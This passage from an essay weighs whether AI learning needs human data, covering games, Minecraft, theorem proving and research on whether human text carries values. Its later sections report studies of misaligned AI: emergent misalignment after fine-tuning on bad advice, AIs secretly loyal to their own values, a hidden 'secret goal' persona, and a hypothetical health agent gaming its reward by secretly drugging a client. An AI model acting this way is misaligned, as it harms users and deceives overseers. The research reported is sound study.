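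None of this guarantees that the trained model stays close to the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem 5 per cent of the time. A learner that writes only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the base model, diverges from it by ln 20, or 3.0 nats. A learner that always writes one bizarre but correct solution, which the base model would produce once in 10⁴⁰ attempts, diverges by 92 nats and earns the same reward. Training usually produces something closer to the first learner, because the bizarre solution almost never appears among the attempts. Over many steps, though, small changes in wording can add up, as small changes in play did in Diplomacy when self-play was not anchored to human play.

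### Whether the reasoning stays readable

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not encourage it to reason in a way that people can follow. An abbreviation, a switch of language or a missing step does not reduce the reward if the model still reaches the right answer, and a shorthand that helps it may lead to more reward than a full sentence would. The bargaining programs of 2017 wrote messages that a partner needed to understand, whereas a reasoning model writes its reasoning for its own use.

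DeepSeek's language test is direct evidence that readability can decline as training continues, but it measured only language mixing in one small model. The larger R1-Zero was hard to read in general use but reasonably coherent on ARC Prize's puzzles. Loss of readability therefore seems to be common but not inevitable. It may also depend on the base model, since DeepSeek suspects that R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English because they made up most of its pretraining text.

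Readable reasoning can also be misleading if it has little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the reasoning affects the answer and whether it is complete enough to check. To measure the effect, the researchers cut the reasoning off at successively earlier points and record how the model's probabilities for the possible answers change. If the probability of option C rises from 0.30 before the model has written anything to 0.92 after a page of argument, the argument mattered, but if it starts at 0.90, the argument hardly mattered. To test completeness, a separate model reads the reasoning without seeing the answer and tries to identify which answer it supports.

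The paper finds that rewarding correct answers alone does not ensure either property, so a model can become more accurate without its written reasoning becoming a better account of its answer. The paper also reports experiments that add both measures to the reward.

Any such reward is again a proxy. DeepSeek's reward for a consistent language counts words in the target language, so fluent nonsense in English would earn the full reward on an English question. The curated examples that made R1 pleasant to read have a similar weakness. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and says that the lifelike reasoning mainly reflects choices DeepSeek's engineers made.

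## How much human competence can be had without human data

DeepSeek-R1-Zero could improve by trial and error because its base model could already produce correct solutions some of the time. A system that learns from scratch has to reach its first success by chance, which in many tasks would take far too long.

### The exploration problem

Suppose a task gives a reward only after 20 correct steps in a row, and a random choice is right one time in ten at each step. A random player succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ tries, which would take a computer making a billion tries a second about 3,000 years. Until the first success, every attempt gets zero reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that 19 correct steps were better than none. Researchers call this the *exploration problem*, and call a reward this rare *sparse*.

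A demonstration shortens the search even if the learner copies it badly. In a 20-step task, a learner that gets each step right half the time succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). A fast simulator can run that many tries, and reinforcement learning can improve the learner from there. At 90 per cent per step, the learner succeeds about once in eight tries.

People can also shorten the search without demonstrating anything. In *reward shaping*, the designer gives the learner a small reward after each correct step. If the learner can continue from the last correct step, it needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. The method still uses human knowledge, because the designer has to know what the steps are, but that knowledge comes through the reward instead of recordings.

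The arithmetic assumes that only one sequence works and that partial progress earns no reward. Some tasks are much easier to start learning. Every game of Go has a winner, even between two random players, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its very first game.

### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

People rarely search blindly, because they recognise much of what they see. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps by removing the recognisable parts. They built a browser game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and opens a door. Players could use the arrow keys but weren't told the goal. The researchers then changed the pictures but kept the layout, rules and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each of the main versions.

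| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| the same textures, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
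| plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| no usable visual cues about objects | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

Knowing what a key is for helped players a good deal. In the original game nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 players did. More basic expectations, such as that anything that stands out is worth a visit, mattered even more. In the last version people wandered almost at random, and many gave up even though the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The most frustrated players probably left first, so the true average for that version may be longer than 20 minutes.

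Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a learning program, on a smaller game that the program could manage. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or about 6,500 when new textures hid what things were. The program needed about 4 million in both cases. Even with the new textures, people needed about 600 times fewer key presses than the program. They still knew that the arrow keys move a figure, that things fall and that games have goals, and they may also learn better from each attempt. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

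The only change that slowed the program down was making things that behaved alike look different, after which it needed nearly twice as many steps. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which responds in the same way to similar patterns wherever they occur. The program had never seen a human player, but its designers had given it an expectation that people also have, that things that look alike will behave alike.

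The study is a strong argument for the value of prior knowledge, but much of this knowledge doesn't come from watching others play. Infants, for example, have a primitive notion of objects at two months. A machine might acquire something similar by playing other games, without any human data.

Prior knowledge can also narrow the search too much. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and the researchers had hidden rewards in the empty space around them. The 30 human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random earned almost four times as much reward.

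### StarCraft and Dota

In the video game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. DeepMind's program AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, and a game takes thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain why they did not expect self-play alone to be enough. A program that has learned to fight with ground units might do better with aircraft, but it would have to construct the right buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft and learn to fly them well before they helped it win. Until then, each attempt would do worse than the ground army, so the reward would push the program back to using ground units.

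AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent, then imitated some of the winning games of the best players. Imitation alone put it above 84 per cent of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days against a league of current and earlier programs, some of them trained only to find weaknesses in the others, and ended above 99.8 per cent. Training used human data throughout. A KL penalty discouraged AlphaStar from departing from the imitation policy, and in some games it received extra reward for following a human player's strategy, such as the order of that player's first 20 buildings and units.

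To find out what each of these contributed, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments on one map, with one of the game's three races and a limited amount of training. They rated the resulting programs on an Elo scale on which a player that never acts scores 0.

| Use of human data | Rating |
|---|---|
| none | 149 |
| imitation only | 936 |
| reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
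| the same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| the same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The easiest opponent built into StarCraft has a rating of 418, so the program without human data could barely play. Reinforcement learning that started from human play added only 84 points to the rating from imitation, while a penalty for departing from human play added another 380. In Diplomacy, too, starting from human play lost most of its value without such a constraint. But in StarCraft the program has no partner whose conventions it must share, and the penalty helps because it keeps the program from dropping rarely used strategies before it has learned to use them well.

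The comparison is somewhat biased towards human data, because Vinyals and colleagues had chosen the network's design by how well it imitated people, and a longer run from scratch might have got further. It shows that their method needed human games, but it doesn't show that every method of learning StarCraft would.

Dota 2 looks just as forbidding. Two teams of five heroes fight over a map for about 45 minutes, which amounts to some 20,000 decisions per hero. Yet OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, learned it by self-play without imitating anyone. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that after ten months of training it beat the world champions by two games to none. The public then played it over four days, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games. (The figure counts 3,140 games that the human side abandoned.)

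OpenAI's engineers supplied a great deal of knowledge in other ways. They wrote a reward with more than 20 entries, based on their familiarity with Dota 2. A win was worth 5 points, but the program also earned 2.25 for destroying an outer tower and 0.006 for each unit of gold, and it lost a point whenever its hero died. Hand-written rules bought the items and chose which abilities to improve. The program played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and it received positions and health as numbers instead of reading them from the screen. The engineers used human games only to vary the shopping lists at random during training, drawing the substitute items from what people usually buy for that hero.

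Berner and colleagues also tried a version with a reward only for winning or losing. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, reaching a rating of 155 to the program's 100. A full-scale run with the detailed reward reached a rating of about 258. The win-only experiment was small, so we can't tell from it how strong a player that reward could have produced with ten months of training.

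Learning without human data worked in Dota, while AlphaStar made little progress without it. One likely reason is that Dota has *creeps*, weak soldiers that march on the enemy base without anyone controlling them. Even if the heroes play badly, one base eventually falls and somebody wins. In StarCraft nothing attacks unless a player orders it to, so two beginners could play for a very long time without either destroying all of the other's buildings. If this explanation is right, whether a program needs demonstrations depends less on the length of a game or the number of possible moves than on how often a beginner's actions affect the reward. Nobody has tested this, for example by adding creeps to StarCraft.

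### Minecraft with and without human video

A Minecraft player starts with nothing in a landscape made of blocks and can gather materials, make tools and dig. Finding a diamond requires wood, then a wooden pickaxe, then stone, iron and a furnace. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes.

A program that plays Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, as people do, is unlikely to complete even the first step, collecting a log, through random exploration. A player facing a tree has to hold down the attack button for 60 frames in a row to get one log. If a program presses the button at random in half of all frames, its chance of success on each try is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁸. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* that reinforcement learning from a random start earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably.

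The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the player pressed, and imitation learning requires that information. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network that infers the player's action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's effect. If a block breaks, the player was almost certainly attacking it. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of internet video, and a second network learned from the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

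The clone chopped trees and sometimes built a crafting table, though it made only 0.19 tables an hour, compared with the paid players' 5.44. That was enough skill for reinforcement learning to improve on. After further imitation of videos for beginners, and with rewards for each item needed along the way to the pickaxe, the program found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of its ten-minute games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent. Paid players given the same goal found diamonds in 15 per cent and made the pickaxe in 12 per cent.

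As in StarCraft, the program needed a KL penalty. Without it, training stalled after the first few items. While the program practised chopping wood, it forgot skills it had learned from the videos but not yet needed. A clone may have skills that earn no reward until much later, and training on reward alone does nothing to preserve them.

The paper says that such tasks are "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning". Seven months later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) described DreamerV3, a program that found diamonds with no human data. Every trained copy found at least one within 100 million steps, about 58 days of play.

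DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what it will see and what reward it will get if it takes a given action. It then practises on predicted sequences of 16 steps, while another network estimates the rewards beyond them. Preventing the world model from learning by reconstructing what it saw reduced performance much more than preventing it from learning through rewards. Learning from reconstructions probably helps when rewards are sparse, because the model learns from every frame of the game, even if the reward is zero.

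But DreamerV3 played an easier version of the game. It used a simplified set of actions, and Hafner and colleagues changed how blocks break because a program that acts partly at random would struggle to keep a key pressed for long. This removed the obstacle that gives a random player one chance in 10¹⁸. The results also aren't directly comparable, because DreamerV3's figure counts copies that found a diamond at some point in training, in 30-minute games, while Baker and colleagues counted how often a trained program succeeded within ten minutes. DreamerV3 therefore shows that the claim of impossibility applied only to particular algorithms and controls, but it doesn't show that the videos were useless.

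Recordings can spare a machine dangerous practice as well as search. A Minecraft character can die thousands of times without doing any damage, but a half-trained robot can break things. For this reason, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) takes the opposite approach to the same task. Its successor program, Dreamer 4, must learn from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play and may practise only inside its own world model, never in the game.

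### Mathematics

A proof checker gives mathematics something like the rules of Go. In the language Lean, people write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to verify every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for a proof by proposing next steps based on what remains to be proved. A proof that passes the check is correct whether or not any person would have thought of it.

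Random text is almost never a valid step in Lean, so an untrained network would face an extreme exploration problem. Hubert and colleagues first trained the network on 300 billion tokens. They then had it imitate 300,000 steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. Each example paired the state of a proof with the step the person took.

AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, a language model turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. Nature Asia (2025) gives the same total. Many of these statements must differ in meaning from the original problems, but a mistranslated problem can still serve as practice because it is a precise statement and the checker can verify a proof of it.

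AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result Google DeepMind (2024) equates with a silver medal. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest.

The table compares what people contributed to each system.

| System | Human demonstrations | Other human contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 971,000 games | rewards for human strategies | above 99.8% of ranked players |
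| AlphaStar, small test without human data | none | rules and a reward for winning | weaker than the easiest built-in opponent |
| OpenAI Five | none | detailed reward, scripted purchases, fewer heroes | beat the world champions 2–0 |
| VPT | about 70,000 hours of video | rewards for items on the way | diamonds in almost 20% of games |
| DreamerV3 | none | simplified actions, easier digging | every copy found a diamond in training |
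| AlphaProof | 300 billion tokens, 300,000 proof steps | about a million problems, the Lean language | three Olympiad problems |

The systems trained without demonstrations got more help from a richer reward or an easier set of actions. AlphaZero needed the least of this help, but board games give a clear result after a few hundred moves at most.

### What an environment cannot teach

All these tasks have a test that does not depend on anyone's habits, such as whether a proof passes the checker or a base falls. The knowledge needed to pass such tests is *discoverable*, meaning that a learner could get it from the environment alone, given enough attempts.

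Other knowledge is *conventional*, meaning that it depends on what people do or decide. The word "dog" refers to dogs because English speakers use it that way. A contract is valid because of what legislators and judges have decided, and eating with one's fingers is rude in some places and expected in others. A machine practising alone cannot learn such conventions, just as a car cannot learn from self-play which side of the road local people drive on.

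Experiments on *emergent communication* test this directly. Researchers give programs a set of meaningless symbols and a task that they can do only by exchanging information. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), Kottur, Moura and colleagues showed one program an object that had one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles. A second program had to find out two of these properties by asking. With plenty of symbols, the pair solved the task almost perfectly in a code that no person could have read, such as one that gave each of the 64 objects its own symbol. The answering program began to use separate symbols for separate properties, as human languages do, only after the researchers cut its vocabulary and removed its memory.

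Even broad statistical features of language don't appear by themselves. People tend to have short words for common things. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues found that their programs gave the most common things the longest messages, because long messages are easier to tell apart and the training didn't penalize length. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the most common things got the shortest messages.

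So a learner can discover that communication is useful and, under the right pressures, develop some of the structure of human language. But these experiments give no sign that it would also develop its vocabulary. The bargaining programs are further evidence, since they started with English and still drifted away from it.

A machine cannot learn words by trial and error in isolation, but a robot that gets coffee when it says "coffee" and a blank look when it says anything else could learn that word by experiment, as a child might. The people who respond are then supplying the information, live instead of in recordings. Silver and Sutton count this as experience, but anyone asking whether a machine can do without people would have to count it as human data.

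Some knowledge is neither a convention nor discoverable by experiment. The date of the Battle of Hastings is an example, because the event is over and only the records are left. Much of what is discoverable in principle would be very difficult or harmful to rediscover. For example, a machine could learn which mushrooms are poisonous by feeding them to people, but people would be poisoned in the process.

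Most skills combine knowledge that a machine can discover for itself with human conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) described driving agents that learned to avoid crashes through self-play. Half an hour of human driving data made the agents slower and more considerate. In mathematics, a machine can discover whether a theorem is true, but the notation is conventional, and so to some extent is the choice of which theorems are worth proving. For AlphaProof, that choice came from a million problems written by people.

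### Teaching a language model without language

Even if the words have to come from people, a model might learn some of the skills it needs to read them elsewhere. In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained networks on music, computer code or strings of brackets. They then fixed everything except the representations of individual words, which the networks learned from Spanish text. Networks trained first on structured material predicted Spanish better than those trained first on random symbols. People wrote the music and the code, but a short program can generate the brackets.

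*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), by Hu, Petty and colleagues, measured how much less text a language model needs if it first trains on machine-made strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Reading such a string requires remembering which brackets are still open, much as reading a long sentence requires remembering the subject until the verb appears. A billion-parameter model trained on these strings and then on ordinary text needed a third fewer tokens to predict text as accurately as one trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of text alone.

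A third is a substantial saving, but the experiment was small. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from about 9,000 times as much text. If training on brackets always saves a third, it would save trillions of tokens at that scale. If it saves a fixed amount, because the model learns a skill once that it would soon have picked up from text anyway, half a billion tokens is negligible. A fixed saving seems more likely to me for something as simple as matching brackets, though richer artificial data could teach more. Either way, the model in the experiment still needed about a billion tokens of human writing to learn what the words mean.

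### Who expects to do without human data

The best-known argument for relying less on human knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and search and learning, two general methods that could use more computing power, overtook these programs. He wants researchers to build machines that can make discoveries as people do, instead of building in what people have already discovered.

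"The Bitter Lesson" argues against knowledge that researchers write in by hand, but it doesn't settle anything about human data. In Sutton's account, the speech recognisers that outperformed systems built on hand-written knowledge learned from recordings of people talking. Language models are a general method that improves with computing power, so their developers can cite the essay in support of their approach. Sutton disagreed in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He granted that language models use massive computation, but said that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

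Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that in mathematics, coding and science, what machines can learn from human data is rapidly approaching a limit. Their reasons are that developers have used up most of the high-quality data or soon will, and that human data does not contain theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover.

The second reason is sound, but it doesn't imply that imitation has little left to contribute. Although a new theorem isn't in existing human writing, many of the steps in its proof may well be. AlphaProof combined human steps into proofs nobody had given it. The first reason, about supply, gives developers a motive to look for other data, but it doesn't show that they can do without the data they already have. Silver and Sutton predict only that experience will come to matter far more than human data, which is compatible with starting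 from human text.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further and plans to use no human data at all. Outsiders can judge this approach mostly by older systems, several of which Silver worked on. AlphaZero learned without human games, but AlphaStar used them because Silver and his colleagues thought self-play would not find StarCraft's strategies. AlphaProof began by training on 300 billion tokens of text.

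Other researchers regard human data as a necessary start. Vinyals and colleagues call it "critical" to AlphaStar's performance, and DeepSeek's researchers credit R1-Zero's success partly to the text its base model was trained on. Their case is strong for existing methods but weaker for all possible methods, because DreamerV3 completed, without human data, a task that had seemed to require human video only months before, although it used an easier interface.

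The disagreement about discoverable knowledge is therefore over how much search a machine needs to acquire it without human data. Human data reduces that search, but better algorithms or faster simulators may make the reduction less important. More computing power would not help a machine acquire conventional knowledge. A machine that had worked out all of physics by itself would still have to learn English from people or texts before it could explain any physics in it.

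## Whether human examples also carry human values

The human writing that a machine learns English from also contains many judgements about how people should behave, in advice columns, court reports, apologies and obituaries. If a model learns these judgements along with the language, a developer who trains a model without human examples also loses a source of decent behaviour.

The argument has three steps:

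1. Human text contains a record of what people approve of and what they refrain from.
2. A model trained to predict this text can reproduce those patterns in its own conduct.
3. A learner that has only a reward has nowhere to get them, unless somebody builds them into the reward.

The first step is hard to deny, but the written record is lopsided. People write more about crimes than about days without any, and they seldom mention what nobody would think of doing. For example, few manuals for care workers warn against selling the patient's furniture. A model can still learn this norm from what is missing. Carers in ordinary writing almost never sell a patient's furniture, so the model gives that action a low probability.

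Knowing about a pattern of behavior is also not enough to make a model follow it. A language model can explain why fraud is wrong and might still commit fraud when it is profitable.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

The most direct test of the second step is to change the training text and see whether the model behaves differently. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer or better material.

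One model was trained on the ordinary data. Another was trained on the same data after a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, which was about 9 per cent of the documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus machine-written news stories, research papers, science fiction and the like, which added about 1 per cent. In one model's extra documents, AI systems in difficult situations took the harmful option, and in the other's they took the right one.

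The researchers then asked each model thousands of questions, each describing a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI's own values. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the extra documents covered the same scenarios. Another 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of harmful choices.

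| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| ordinary, plus harmful AI conduct | 51 | 40 |
| ordinary, plus good AI conduct | 9 | 6 |

Documents about AI systems that behaved well greatly reduced harmful choices, even on questions the documents did not cover. Documents about AI systems that behaved badly had little effect. The researchers asked each question with the answers in both orders, so a model with no preference would score about 50. The scores of 45 and 51 therefore look more like no preference than a preference for harm.

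Tice and colleagues note that many of the good documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. The model trained on almost no text about AI had no such examples. Explicit accounts of someone holding back may therefore teach a model more than the absence of bad behaviour does.

The experiment is good evidence that models reproduce conduct they have read about, but much weaker evidence that ordinary human writing makes them behave well. Other language models wrote the helpful documents at the researchers' request, and removing what people had written about AI made the model choose better. Each version was also trained only once, and the models picked answers to short questions instead of acting.

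### The assistant as a character

Human writing includes the words of saints, swindlers and fictional killer robots, and a model that predicts it well must be able to continue all of them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, base an account of chat assistants on this in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They credit the general idea to earlier writers.

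In their account, a base model is like an author who can write many characters, or *personas*. Post-training (everything after pretraining) selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The author doesn't have to share a character's aims, but a reader who knows the character can predict much of what comes next.

Some of their evidence comes from odd things assistants write. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using a phrase about a secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but stories about dangerous AI often mention them.

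The networks' internal activity provides other evidence. Anthropic's *The Assistant Axis* compared this activity across many roles, such as consultant, analyst, ghost and hermit. It varied most along a direction that corresponded to how much the role resembled an assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, the same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional people.

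If this account is right, a model learns many characters from human text, and the assistant's values depend on which one later training selects. This supports only a weaker form of the second step, because a model that can reproduce the conduct of decent people can also reproduce the conduct of people who are not decent.

The account also fits the third step. Marks and colleagues point out that a network which learned chess from random play has no human characters to draw on, so any goal-directed behaviour it develops must come from somewhere else.

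### Bad advice and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to other kinds of bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 unrelated prompts.

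Every set of wrong answers produced misaligned models, and the correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text and looked for features that had become more active after the bad fine-tuning. The most important one, which they call the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models removed much of the misconduct. In the pretraining text,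 this feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters.

The persona account explains this as an inference about who would give such advice. Suppose a model starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the adviser is conscientious rather than malicious. A conscientious adviser gives a dangerous answer one time in a hundred, and a malicious one does so half the time. Each dangerous answer in training multiplies the odds of malice by 0.5/0.01 = 50. The odds of malice are about 1 to 20 after one dangerous answer, 2.5 to 1 after two, and 125 to 1 after three.

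By the same reasoning, the effect should disappear if the user asks for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. A conscientious programmer would then write it too, so the code reveals nothing about the programmer's character. Marks and colleagues report that training with such requests, a method called *inoculation prompting*, does prevent the broad misalignment.

But training does not follow this calculation exactly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then completely removed its misalignment with 200 harmless examples. In the calculation, each good answer only halves the odds of malice, so 200 could not outweigh thousands of bad ones. Marks and colleagues also think the strict version of this view is somewhat too strong, because it holds that fine-tuning only updates the model's beliefs about the author.

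Later work has found the effect in other models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises experiments in which training on bad medical, financial and sports advice misaligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Even a minimal add-on that could shift a layer's output in only one direction was enough to cause the effect. These models can still refuse a direct request for something harmful, so the effect differs from a jailbreak, which tricks a model into complying.

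The effect also depends on what else is in the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models fine-tuned on the same kinds of bad advice, but with ordinary conversations making up half of the data. Only one model became clearly misaligned, giving bad answers 18 per cent of the time, with a margin of 8 points. Wang and colleagues also found that training on data written by people caused broad misalignment only when the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

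Emergent misalignment is evidence that human text carries malice as well as decency, and that a little training can bring out the malice. It also suggests that models learn which kinds of conduct go together. Nothing in the fine-tuning data connected bad advice about brakes with bank robbery. The model most likely learned from human writing that people who don't mind causing one kind of harm tend not to mind causing others. If kinds of good conduct are linked in the same way, training a model to be honest in one area could make it more considerate in others, although these experiments did not measure that.

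Pretraining seems to influence where the misconduct appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a base model's internal activity to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions after narrow fine-tuning. They also tried different training schedules, but none taught the model the narrow task equally well while clearly improving its behavior elsewhere.

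Better examples in pretraining are not a reliable defence either. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

### Predicting people and being like them

All of this evidence concerns what models write. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, argues that a model that writes like a person need not resemble one, because predicting people is a different task from being like them, and a harder one.

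One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. The person writing a line picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes 8,633 first. A model predicting the line from left to right has to factor 8,633 to work out that 89 comes next. With large primes, multiplying is still easy, but no known method can factor the product in practice.

Another example is an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess which mistakes they will make. She can play those mistakes convincingly without being prone to them herself. On this view, models might likewise be imitating the cognitive biases they share with people.

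The objection applies to values too. To predict a letter of apology, a model must learn what a sorry person writes, but it doesn't have to be sorry. It must also predict the letters of people who only pretend to be sorry. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if such systems ended up thinking as people do.

One reader of the post agreed that the models are trained on prediction, but replied that this doesn't establish what kind of system the training produces. The same reader pointed out that being human, like prediction, is a task with no ceiling at human ability, since a cleverer person would do better at it. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading of his claim, that prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

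Another reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* says people use "GPT" for two different things and that "simulator" is a good word for one of them. It quotes the writer janus, who uses "simulator" for models that can generate a course of events by repeatedly sampling from their own predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, argues that people are predictors too, because at one level of description a brain predicts what its senses will receive next. If so, learning by prediction does not rule out having values.

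Yudkowsky's distinction is compatible with the persona account, which separates the author from the character. Safety then depends on whether the author has aims of its own. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims. At the other, it is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and might one day stop.

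Their observations are mixed. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a computer file and continued the file. That looks like plain prediction, with no sign of a hidden agenda.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message announcing a coin toss. Heads meant the assistant would be asked an easy probability question, and tails meant it would be asked to write a program to poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its base model gave the two about equal probability in tests of this kind. The assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that was meant to be the user's.

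Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason not to infer a model's motives from its tone. It does not settle whether the model will keep behaving decently, because a model that accurately predicts a kind person will behave kindly for as long as it keeps predicting that person. The prediction is least reliable in situations unlike anything in the training text, where a KL penalty also fails as a constraint.

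### Rewards from measured outcomes

Silver and Sutton want future systems to learn mainly from experience, so they need another way to make those systems do what people want. They propose *grounded rewards*, which come from measured effects on the world, such as exam results, energy use or carbon dioxide levels. No single measurement would suit every user, so a neural network would combine measurements according to what the user has asked for.

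In a simple version, the agent's reward is

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n,

where each x is a measurement and each w is a weight. Learning then takes place on two levels. The agent looks for behaviour that makes r large, and the reward network changes the weights when users report that they are more or less satisfied. A small amount of human feedback could thus steer a large amount of independent learning.

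Silver and Sutton expect some mistakes to be easier to correct when the reward can change in response to people's reactions. If an agent pursued a badly chosen target, people would show signs of concern and the reward would change before much harm was done. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other. They concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret.

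Suppose a health agent has to improve a client's sleep and resting heart rate. Its reward is the number of hours slept, minus a tenth of a point for every heartbeat per minute above 60, or plus a tenth for every beat below. At first the client sleeps 6.5 hours and has a resting heart rate of 72, so the reward is 6.5 − 1.2 = 5.3. The figures for the agent's options are invented:

| What the agent arranges | Hours of sleep | Heart rate | Reward | What a person would take for granted |
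|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks and an earlier bedtime | 7.5 | 66 | 6.9 | |
| no early shifts and no evenings with friends | 8.5 | 65 | 8.0 | the client still wants a job and friends |
| a sedative and a heart drug, secretly added to drinks | 9.5 | 54 | 10.1 | nobody drugs a client without consent |
| the tracker on the wrist of a sleepy athlete | 10 | 48 | 11.2 | the numbers should be the client's own |

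The sensible plan receives the lowest reward. A human health coach would reject the other three plans even if no one had forbidden them, and a model trained on records of such coaches would almost never propose them. The reward omits everything in the last column, as described in the third step of the argument.

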